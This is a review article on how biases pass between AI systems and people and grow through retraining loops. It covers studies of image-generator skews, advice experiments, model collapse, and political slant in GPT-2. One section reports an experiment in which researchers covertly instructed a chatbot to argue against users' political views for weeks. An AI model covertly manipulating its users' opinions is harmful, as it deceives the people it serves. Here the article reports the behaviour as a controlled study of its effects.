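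Results on sex are mixed for more recent models from other companies. The job closest to financial manager in *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (2025) is chief executive. In the paper's small samples, every chief executive generated by Google's Imagen 4 and the open model FLUX.1-dev was White, but about half were women.

In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) wrote 25 prompts based on university lecture topics and used them to generate 250 pictures with each of two models, Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Totals calculated from their counts show that in pictures of one person, 93% of GPT Image 2's figures were men and 84% had light skin, compared with 76% and 95% for Imagen 4. About 74% of US bachelor's students in computer science are men, so Imagen 4 roughly reproduced that gender imbalance and GPT Image 2 exaggerated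 it. When GPT Image 2 drew groups, however, only 52% of the people were men.

The skew towards White people is more consistent. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared generated pictures with US census data and found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people more than the two other models tested. The skew also appears when prompts name no occupation. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and found that over 96% of the people generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 were White. Gemini generated mostly women, while GPT generated mostly men.

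Repeating the financial-manager experiment with a current model might therefore give a different result. If half the pictures showed White women, participants might choose White women more often afterwards, and the slant towards men might even shrink.

### How far the results support a "snowball effect"

In their abstract, Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect" in which small errors in judgement grow into much larger ones. The face experiment tests this claim best because it is the only one of the three in which the AI learned from participants' own answers. The slant was 3 points in the first group's answers, 15 in the network's and 11 in participants' answers in the last block of stage three. The network produced the whole increase. People moved towards its level but took on only about three-quarters of its slant.

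The gain over this single pass was about 3.7 using the last block, or 2 using the average over all six. A snowball effect would require the slant to keep growing in later rounds, but the researchers never trained a second network on the stage-three answers. We can use the small model of noisy labels from the previous section to roughly estimate what would have happened. It predicts that a network trained on labels with a slant of 11.4 points, and as consistent as the original participants' answers, would give answers with a slant of about 27 points. If people again took on three-quarters of that, their slant would be about 20 points after the second round. The gain would have dropped to 1.8, but the slant would still be growing.

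This projection could be too low, since the same model predicted only half of the first network's slant. It could also be much too high, because it assumes people would keep trusting an AI that answers "more sad" 77% of the time when the true share is half. They might eventually notice the discrepancy. The projection also leaves out fresh data, which would reduce the growth.

A real product would probably record the answers people settled on after seeing the AI's suggestion. If participants switched equally often in both directions, their final answers in stage three would have been "more sad" about 59% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for their first answers. In that case, training on final answers would feed more of the network's slant back into the loop.

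Practice had already removed the participants' initial slant before they met the network, so the network gave them a new slant rather than amplifying one they still had. The first group's slant also shrank after its first block of trials, so a network trained only on practised participants would have had a smaller slant to exaggerate. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) comes closer to testing amplification, since all four groups in its first experiment had a reliable gender stereotype at baseline.

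It is also unclear how long the absorbed slant lasts, as Glickman and Sharot acknowledge. They measured it while people were still working with the AI or in the trials immediately afterward. If it faded within a day, it could enter training data only through answers that people gave during or soon after using the system. In a simulated medical diagnosis task, Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people still made the AI's errors after its help had ended.

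No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the three experiments, so support for them comes from Glickman and Sharot's own follow-ups and from studies with different tasks. Glickman and Sharot proposed making people aware that an AI may bias them, but did not test this remedy. One of the studies with different tasks, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), reports that such warnings reduce the slant people absorb.

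## When people keep, resist or reverse a slant they were shown

Glickman and Sharot measured people's slant while they were using an AI or moments afterwards. Other researchers have taken the AI away, reversed its slant, tested medical students and teachers, or given people a slanted chatbot for eight weeks. People took on anywhere from nearly all of the slant to almost none of it.

### Errors that outlast the AI

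In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each picture contained 2,500 cells in two colours, and a patient had the disease if, say, dark cells outnumbered light ones. A simulated AI labelled every sample positive or negative. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but made the same mistake on all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light, so its errors amounted to a slant.

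People could easily do the task without help. Among 169 psychology students in the first experiment, those working alone misjudged an average of 0.7 of the ten critical samples, while those with the AI misjudged 2.2. In the second experiment, the researchers switched the AI off and gave everyone 25 more samples. In the third, half the participants used the AI first and then worked alone, and the other half did the reverse. Vicente, Matute and colleagues later gave 86 medical students the two-part task from the second experiment (*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, 2025).

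| Participants | Errors on critical samples with the AI | Errors after losing it | Errors without any AI so far | Evenly split samples judged the AI's way: after losing it / without any AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people recruited online | 35% | 18% | 5% | 58% / 43% |
| 197 people recruited online | 37% | 33% | 7% | 74% / 53% |
| 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% | 76% / 39% |

People kept making between 45% and 87% of the extra errors after the AI was removed. The slant also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. Practising alone first didn't protect people, since the error rate of those who did so rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was introduced. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough to protect them either, though 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had spotted some.

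Vicente and Matute describe this influence as long-term, but the unaided samples came straight after the aided ones, in the same session. The medical students also got no feedback on their answers, so they couldn't find out that they had learned a wrong rule. In a hospital, clinicians might discover the error from later test results, if someone compared those results with the original diagnosis.

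Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* that the 2023 experiments involved no trained medical professionals and no approved diagnostic software. The medical students were closer to the profession, but the disease was invented, so their training gave them no advantage.

The effect of good advice may persist too. On the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, students who had used it made almost no errors once they no longer had it, while the other students had an error rate of 2%. This is weak evidence, because the significance test appears to treat each student's answers as independent.

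Warning people about an AI's errors reduces its influence on them but doesn't remove it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute told some users of a similar simulated AI that it was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but people who heard about the errors followed bad advice less often and picked up less of the slant. A general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also helped, but warned users still made more errors than people who had no AI.

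### Advice that strengthens or reverses a stereotype

People come to an experiment with opinions about men and women, but not about invented tissue samples. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan and colleagues tested what happens when an AI agrees or disagrees with people's opinions about men and women.

Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that best fitted each face. In earlier work, raters had scored every trait for how strongly they associated it with men or with women. A participant's slant was the difference between the average score of the traits they chose for men and the average score of those they chose for women. Everyone judged 24 faces alone and then 24 new ones with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI.

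Participants started with a stereotyped slant. Recommendations that followed the stereotypes increased it, and recommendations that contradicted them, such as male-typed traits for women, reversed it. The researchers measured how well each kind of recommendation carried over to people's answers by dividing the slant in the answers they gave with recommendations by the slant in the recommendations themselves.

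| Experiment | People | Form of the advice | Slant passed on, stereotyped advice | Slant passed on, counter-stereotyped advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Two highlighted traits | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | 191 | Two highlighted traits | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | 192 | Short descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, mostly using the exact traits | 51% | 45% (difference not reliable) |
| 4 | 196 | Descriptions that GPT-3.5 worded more freely | 51% | 40% (difference not reliable) |

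Counter-stereotyped advice spread less well, though the difference was reliable only when the advice consisted of just a pair of traits. Participants resisted it mainly when it concerned men. They were less willing to give female-typed traits to men, but accepted male-typed traits for women as readily as female-typed ones.

These percentages ignore where participants started, which could account for much of the asymmetry. Someone who already leans towards a stereotype needs a smaller push to give a stereotyped answer than to give the opposite one. Suppose that both kinds of advice push equally hard. The results of experiment 2 then fit the formula

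slant in answers = 8.5 + 0.375 × slant in recommendations

where fully stereotyped recommendations have a slant of 100 and fully counter-stereotyped ones a slant of −100. The formula gives 46 and −29, as observed. The 8.5 is the stereotype that people bring with them. It is an inference from the two percentages and not something Allan and colleagues measured.

Suppose also that this happens in a loop, where developers train each new AI on the answers people gave with AI help, the AI exactly copies the slant in those answers, and new people with the same initial stereotype use it in each round.

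| Round | Slant of an AI that starts stereotyped | Slant of an AI that starts counter-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 1 | 46 | −29 |
| 2 | 26 | −2 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Equilibrium | 14 | 14 |

The counter-stereotyped AI becomes stereotyped by round 3. Both versions end up with the same mild stereotype, because people add a little of their own in every round. A developer who corrected a model once would therefore lose the correction if later versions learned from users' answers. The stereotype would eventually level off, though. If each AI exaggerated the slant in its data by half, the stereotype would level off at a higher value, 29. It would keep growing until it hit a ceiling only if each AI multiplied the slant by more than about 2.7.

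The recommendations stayed on screen while participants answered, so these experiments can't show whether participants' impressions of the faces changed or they just agreed with the recommendations. Allan and colleagues did not test how participants judged faces after the recommendations were gone.

### Choosing job candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people play recruiter in 1,526 hiring scenarios across 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the CVs for quality and used names and club memberships to suggest the candidates' race. Each participant compared White men with men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic.

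Without an AI, or with one that recommended both groups equally, participants chose White and non-White candidates at the same rates. When the AI favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. The moderately slanted versions were based on real language models, which had favoured White candidates in 61% to 84% of cases, depending on the type of job and the groups compared. The severely slanted versions recommended only one group. According to HR Dive, a personnel management news site, participants' choices matched the moderate slant and were only slightly less slanted than the severe one.

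Participants resisted the severe slant, but only weakly. They favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time, which is 40 percentage points above an even split, compared with 50 for the AI.

Neither participants' hiring experience nor their own beliefs about race and status made a difference. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. This could raise the selection of candidates who went against the job's stereotype by 13%. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies include such tests in hiring training.

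Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that Wilson and colleagues' experiment closes a "vicious loop", in which people's slanted decisions become training data for the next model. However, Wilson and colleagues did not train a model on participants' choices.

### Checking an AI's work

People can accept an AI's mistakes even when their job is to find them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave 2,784 participants tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked them to check figures that an AI had extracted. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. When they also had to type in the right figure for each one they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors.

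A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. It also mattered little whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong, which suggests that people don't depend on a good first impression to trust an AI. Participants' attitudes to AI, which the researchers had measured in a subset a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

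Beck and colleagues studied errors in general, not a slant, but their result still matters for feedback loops. A figure that someone accepted to avoid typing looks the same in the records as one they properly checked, so developers who train on those records would treat both as verified by a person.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on marking, a task from their own job. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

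After a harsh suggestion, teachers' own marks averaged 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the raw averages differ by 14%. After a lenient suggestion, the supposed source made no reliable difference. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the AI most.

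Uneven checking of this kind can turn unslanted errors into a slant. Suppose an AI grader is too harsh as often as it is too lenient, by three points either way. When its suggestions are labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague, teachers correct the harsh errors less and the lenient ones just as much. This would lower the average final mark by roughly 0.10 to 0.15 points. A new grader trained on the teachers' final marks would learn to be slightly harsh.

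### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slant in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unaltered chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

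Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes in support of about 1 percentage point and 21 percentage points. The confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert chatbot may have had no effect on this question.

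The covert chatbot seldom had an opening to discuss basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to the app. Low exposure does not explain the whole difference. Adjusting for it raised the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, although they received more than twice as many persuasive messages.

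The messages were also weak. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The survey's timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it.

Part of such a change can last at least three weeks. In a side experiment during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it positively or gave a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later, so 60% of the effect remained. None of the other experiments described here followed people for that long after exposure.

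In the main experiment, the covert chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so the experiment is a better test of persuasion than of slant. A chatbot with a political slant would push everyone the same way and would agree with many of its users. The experiment can't show how much such a chatbot would harden those users' existing views.

### Why the results differ

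| Experiment | Who judged what | How the AI's view reached them | When the researchers measured it | How much got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* | Students and people recruited online; invented disease | Label on every sample | During use and just after | 15–30 extra errors per 100 critical samples, then 13–26 |
| Vicente and colleagues | Medical students; invented disease | Label on every sample | During use and just after | 34 extra errors per 100, then 25 |
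| *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* | People recruited online; strangers' characters | Advice on every face | During use | 21–51% of the slant |
| Wilson and colleagues | People playing recruiter; job candidates | Advice in every slanted scenario | During use | Up to 80% of a severe slant |
| Beck and colleagues | Study participants; figures from company reports | An answer to check every time | During use | More errors when correcting took effort |
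| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers; one exercise | One suggested mark | During use | About half of a harsh error |
| Velez and colleagues | Voters; an economic policy | Passing remarks in 3.4% of conversations | Weekly and after eight weeks | About 1 percentage point |

The covert chatbot's results most likely differ from the rest because of how the slant reached people. In the other experiments, people saw an answer beside the case they had to decide, and accepting it saved effort. Beck and colleagues' typing requirement shows that a little extra work is enough to discourage corrections. Users of the covert chatbot had no decision to make about basic income while chatting, so accepting its passing remarks saved them no effort.

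Existing opinions probably matter less. An AI could easily give people a slant about tissue samples, on which they had no opinion to defend, but one open conversation also shifted many people's views on basic income.

Hiding a slant doesn't seem to make it more influential. Many people still followed the diagnostic AI after noticing its errors, recruiters mostly went along with an AI that recommended only one racial group, and open argument worked far better than covert argument. But people who notice a slant may stop using the system. People with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the unaltered one and were less willing to keep using it.

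The evidence on expertise is thin. Medical students and teachers both followed bad advice, but the students' task involved an invented disease and the teachers had a list of the right answers. Neither task required the expert knowledge needed to spot errors that others would miss, so the results don't show how a radiologist would treat bad advice about a real scan.

The effect of time is also unclear, because nobody has run the same task for both an hour and several weeks. Errors increased during the sessions with the diagnostic AI, while the weekly surveys of chatbot users showed no clear build-up over eight weeks.

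None of these experiments clearly showed people ending up more slanted than the AI they used. If that holds in real use, any growth in the slant has to come from the model. In a loop without fresh data, if users pass on 80% of a slant, it grows only if the model enlarges it by more than a quarter in each round. If users pass on 30%, the model has to more than triple it.

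## Retraining on a model's own labels: when growth has a ceiling

A slant can also grow without changing anyone's mind, if a developer trains each new model on labels that the previous one produced. Taori and Hashimoto ran such loops for up to 90 rounds and proved a limit on how far the slant can grow.

They had in mind a tool that tags photographs. Some users tag their own pictures, others accept the tool's tags, and both groups post the results online. A developer who later gathers pictures from the web to update the tool collects both kinds of tag. Taori and Hashimoto reduce this to four steps:

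1. People label n₀ examples, and the developer trains a first model on them.
2. People label m new examples, and the current model labels k others.
3. The developer adds both batches to all the data gathered so far and trains a new model on everything.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The new pictures always come from the same source, so only the labels can drift. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors, but an argmax model labels them all "nurse". If the developer adds as many model-labelled pictures as the original data contains, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%, halfway between 67% and 100%. A second batch of the same size would raise it to 89%. A model that samples its labels keeps the share at 67%.

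Human labels limit this growth. If people label half of every new batch, the batch as a whole is 83% nurses, so the share of nurses in the data can approach 83% but never pass it. If people label a fifth, the limit is 93%.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The theorem generalises this example. Let δ be the largest faithfulness error the model can have, whatever labels its training data carry. Then in every round, averaged over many runs of the loop,

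extra slant in the model's outputs ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

where "extra" means compared with the original human labels. If the model labels half of the new data, the extra slant can never exceed twice δ. If it labels 80%, the limit is five times δ.

To see why, let b be the extra slant in the training data at some point. The model's new labels have an extra slant of at most b + δ, and the new human labels have none. The extra slant of the whole new batch is therefore at most

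k(b + δ)/(m + k)

A new batch can make the data more slanted only if the batch is more slanted than the existing data, which is impossible once b reaches (k/m)δ. The model's outputs can be up to δ more slanted than the data, which gives the total in the theorem. With δ = 3 points and 80% model labels, the slant can grow by at most 12 points in the data and 15 in the outputs.

The loop approaches this ceiling slowly, because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing dataset. If every model errs by the full δ, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−m/(m + k)), where N is the size of the dataset. A larger share of model labels raises the ceiling and slows the approach to it. Halving the distance takes four times as much data when the model labels half of each batch, and 32 times as much when it labels 80%.

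This ceiling is consistent with the earlier illustration, in which a gain of 1.5 and one-fifth fresh data produced runaway growth, because the theorem's δ must be large enough for the worst case. With a constant gain of 1.5, the model's error grows with the slant, adding 1.5 points to a slant of 3 but 15 points to a slant of 30. In practice, developers can measure only the error of their current model, so if the error later grows, the ceiling they calculated will be too low.

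Taori and Hashimoto also assume that people's own labelling never changes, that the model's share of new labels stays constant, and that only one model feeds the loop. None of these assumptions fits the web well. They mention ChatGPT as a reason the model's share might rise quickly, and note that people choose which outputs to post.

### Three early tests

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theorem on systems that are now old. Their first test used CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small synthetic pictures, arranged so that half showed dogs. The first classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, and each round added 5,000. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures classified as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80% of the added pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labeled 50%. Both increases were well within the theorem's limits.

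Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% over the same rounds because the dataset had grown tenfold. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen no reason to stop. The growing dataset also seems to have reduced the faithfulness error, which kept the slant small. When the researchers trained each new model on a random 50,000 of the accumulated pictures, the slant grew more and came closer to the theoretical limit.

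The second test used imSitu, the collection of activity photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used to measure amplification. For activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the people in the data were female, but the first model already predicted 90%. Within 16 rounds, the predicted share reached 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50% model labels. For activities that mostly showed men, the predictions became more male. The theorem's limit was too loose to be useful here, because with an initial error of 20 points it allowed an increase of 40 or 100 points when only 30 were possible.

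For the third test, they had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, complete sentences from the web, and the model supplied 80% of the new text in each round. One version used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Another used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely options. They tracked toxic language and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text.

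| Text | Quotation marks per text, first to last round | Toxic texts, first to last round | Coherence score | Five-word sequences copied from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.1 | 23% | – | – |
| Beam search | 2.5 to 5.7 | 14.5% to 11.5% | 0.35 | 11% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 to 0.6 | 14.5%, unchanged | 0.29 | 2% |
| Beam search, overfitted model | 0.5 to 0.8 | 19% to 17% | 0.26 | 25% |

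With beam search, the loop made the text more repetitive but less toxic. The model's output was already more repetitive and less toxic than human writing, and the loop amplified both differences. A loop therefore does not necessarily exaggerate the bias that people started with.

Repetition also exceeded the calculated limit. Given the first model's error, the limit from the formula is about 4.5 extra quotation marks by round 13, but the model produced 5.6. This doesn't refute the proof, because beam search does not meet the theorem's conditions, but it shows that estimating δ from the first round is risky.

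The last row of the table shows a remedy that Taori and Hashimoto tested. They overfitted the language model, training it for five times as many steps, to make it behave more like a sampler, as closely fitted classifiers can. This reduced the number of quotation marks in the last round from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model copied more than twice as many five-word sequences from its training data. Nucleus sampling drifted less than the overfitted model, scored higher on coherence and copied far less. Overfitting is therefore more useful as evidence for their explanation than as a practical remedy.

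### Model collapse and the value of old data

Sampling keeps the share of nurses at two-thirds only on average. Suppose a developer discards the old data in every round and trains the next model on 1,000 newly sampled labels. The share changes a little by chance each time, and nothing returns it to two-thirds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a loop must end with a single answer, and that each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. Two-thirds of such loops would therefore end with only nurses and one-third with only doctors.

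If two answers are both common, it would take about 1,300 rounds on average for one of them to disappear, according to a standard formula from population genetics. Rare answers disappear much sooner. An answer with a share of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch of 1,000, and once absent it cannot come back.

Shumailov and colleagues call the whole process model collapse. In its early stage a model loses rare cases, and in its late stage its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. They demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, by training each generation on text from the previous one. The model's predictions of real text got worse. When they mixed in 10% of the original text at each generation, the damage was minor, but they also trained those models for twice as long, which confounds the comparison. They generated the text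 with beam search, which favors probable text, so some of the damage may have come from that method rather than from chance losses.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw old data away. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, then on stories written by the previous model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse with each round. When they added the new stories to the old ones, performance held steady or improved, even without new human-made data. Models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference.

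For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, they proved that the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error if new data replace the old, but at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error if all data stay. When all data stay, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total at that point, so their random noise adds a term proportional to 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum of these terms stays finite.

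Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) lists six in use. Under the strictest, any increase in error is a collapse, including one of 64%. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test on pictures of faces, the error still rose when they kept the old data, though more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Random noise partly cancels out over many rounds, but a slant does not. Suppose every model's outputs are 3 points more slanted than its training data, and each round produces as many new examples as there were at the start. The recursion behind Taori and Hashimoto's theorem then gives the following extra slant in the training data.

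| Treatment of the data | After 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model labels replace the old data | 27 points | Maximum possible | Maximum possible |
| Old data stay, all new labels come from the model | 5.8 points | 12.6 points | Maximum possible |
| Old data stay, people supply half of the new labels | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 3 points |

Keeping old data without adding new human data slows the growth of a persistent slant but doesn't stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured prediction error, not slant, and their models always sampled their outputs. They left open what would happen if a model always gave its most likely output.

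### How much human data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a simple model that estimates the average and spread of bell-curve data. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples without marking which are which. They prove that the estimates converge on the truth as long as a fixed share of each batch, however small, is real. This requirement is weaker than the one in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*.

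The share of real data can shrink and still be enough if it shrinks slowly. With batches of equal size, the condition holds if the real share in round t falls in proportion to 1/log t, but not if it falls in proportion to 1/√t.

Convergence can take impractically long, though. The estimate of the average improves at the best possible rate while less than half of each batch is generated. Beyond that, improvement slows, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting and removing generated data is still worthwhile.

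Their model also has no systematic tendency to push the average in one direction, so human data only have to correct random errors. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, analyse a similar loop but include the temperature setting, which at values below 1 makes likely answers likelier still. Let h be an answer's share in human data, p its share in the training data, τ(p) its share in the model's outputs at the chosen temperature, and μ the number of new human examples per generated one. At equilibrium,

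(1 + μ)p = τ(p) + μh

The table solves this equation for two possible answers, a temperature of 0.5, and human data in which 53% give the first answer.

| Human share of new data | First answer's share in the training data | First answer's share in the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 56% | 62% |
| Half | 66% | 79% |
| One-fifth | 90% | 99% |

A small share of human data can therefore be enough to correct random errors eventually, yet still let one answer take over almost completely when the temperature is low. The outcome can also depend on chance. With one-fifth human data, if the first answer happened to make up less than 49% of the starting dataset, it would end at about 12%.

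Marchi and colleagues' main result is a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability. It is higher than an earlier analysis implied, because that analysis measured distance in a way that makes completely different distributions look close when there are many possible outputs. The new ratio is very cautious, so a loop that falls short of it isn't necessarily unstable. For the two answers in the table, it would be at least 18 human examples for every generated one, although a ratio of two to one already keeps the slant in the data below 6 points.

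In all these loops, the human data stay the same whatever the model does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers models that change the outcomes they predict. A video platform, for instance, promotes videos that it expects people to watch for longer, and the promotion makes people watch them for longer. In the simplest version,

next prediction = (quality + β × current prediction)/(1 + λ)

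where β is the strength of the feedback and λ is a penalty on large predictions, which the developer chooses. The gain is β/(1 + λ), so a large enough penalty brings it below 1 however strong the feedback is. If β is the same for every video, the predictions settle in proportion to quality, and the platform ranks the videos correctly.

If β differs between videos, the loop can settle and still be unfair. For two equally good videos, one with a β of 0.5 and the other with a β of 0.8, Hardt's formula without a penalty gives final predictions of 2 and 5 times their quality. With λ = 1, the predictions are 0.67 and 0.83 times their quality, so the penalty narrows the gap without closing it. "Quality" in the formula means the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If viewers avoid some presenters out of prejudice, the effect of that prejudice is included in "quality", and retraining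 will preserve it.

### Using the loop for redress

Taori and Hashimoto note that their proof also works in reverse, so if every model is less slanted than its training data, the slant falls over the rounds. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tried to use this effect deliberately.

They first measured the harm from such loops. In one set-up, each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In another, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's pictures. The tests used two sets of digit images, coloured to create a majority and a minority group, and two sets of face images. When only the labels came from earlier models, accuracy on digits fell by 10–15% over 40 rounds. For photographs of house numbers, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions widened by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

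Chains of generators did more damage. In one collection of faces, the sex the researchers treated as the minority fell to 0% of the generated pictures. The direction of the drift was hard to predict. Handwritten digits converged on a shape like an 8 and house numbers on a 3, so the drift favoured opposite classes in the two datasets. The results from the face classifiers are weaker evidence because those classifiers were little better than guessing from the start.

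A developer could easily have missed all this. Each classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate, with no gap in error rates between the groups, when measured against the previous model's labels. The decline appeared only in comparison with the original labels.

Wyllie and colleagues based their remedy on "algorithmic reparation", a proposal by Davis and colleagues to use machine learning to compensate people for past discrimination, or to abandon a system where that is the better choice. The resulting algorithm, STAR, draws more examples than a training batch needs, usually 25% more. It sorts them by group and by the label a model gave them, then fills the batch with equal numbers from each combination where possible and fills any remaining places at random. The model trained on these batches then labels or generates data for the next model, so the correction is passed on in the same way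 as the bias.

In chains of classifiers, STAR reduced the gaps between groups on both digit datasets and one of the two face datasets. It failed on the other because the generator produced too few pictures of people from several racial groups for resampling to make up the shortfall. In chains of generators, STAR usually worked better when applied to the generators than to the classifiers, though this sometimes reduced accuracy. The experiments used equal numbers in place of a real decision about who is owed what, and Wyllie and colleagues do not claim that their results amount to justice.

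STAR improved classifiers much less when half the training data were real, though those classifiers were more accurate and fairer to begin with. Human labels limit helpful shifts as well as harmful ones. By Taori and Hashimoto's formula, if people supply half of the new labels, a correction of 3 points per model can move the outputs at most 6 points from the human starting point.

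## Language models trained on their own text

Researchers disagree about whether slants grow when language models are repeatedly trained on their own text. A political slant grew in an early experiment with GPT-2, and a gender gap grew in a small modern model in 2026. Another 2026 study tested seven traits and found growth in only a few runs, except under one kind of training. The studies differ in their baseline for measuring slant, how the models generated text, and how much of that text the models were trained on.

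Experiments also differ in where each round of training starts. In continual training, researchers start each new version from the previous version's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. In restarted training, they start every round from the same original model, so one round affects the next only through the generated text.

### Political slant in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had it write 1,518 new articles, which became the training data for the next version. They continued for ten rounds and used a separate classifier to judge the political leaning of the models' articles.

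The share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% for the first model, which was trained only on human-written news, to 67.6% in round six, and then levelled off. A model that matched the human articles would have produced 33%. So 20 points of the 34-point excess at the peak were present before the model was trained on any of its own text. GPT-2 already leaned right before it was trained on the articles, with 46.8% of its output right-leaning and only about 5% left-leaning.

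Some of the later growth may have occurred because the models generated text without random sampling. This deterministic generation can exaggerate a majority, as argmax does. In the 2025 conference version, Wang and colleagues report simulations in which a slant grows even without the chance losses that drive model collapse.

The political measurements became less reliable as the writing got worse, because the classifier had been trained on real news and by round ten the articles were repetitive and largely incoherent. Even with the first model, the classifier labeled one article centrist with over 99% confidence, although it consisted mostly of repeated sentences about deporting immigrants and similar themes. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, did not reveal the decline. Lower perplexity is normally better, but here it fell throughout because repetition is easy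 to predict.

Keeping human articles in the training data reduced the slant. When the researchers included a random 10% of the human articles in every round, the right-leaning share in round ten was 41.9%. When they trained each version on all earlier and new data, it was 42.7%. Both are below the 53.7% for the model trained only on human articles. This is odd, because adding slanted text to human text shouldn't reduce a slant. Chance may have played a part. The study covers 66 models, just enough for one chain of 11 in each of its six conditions, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs.

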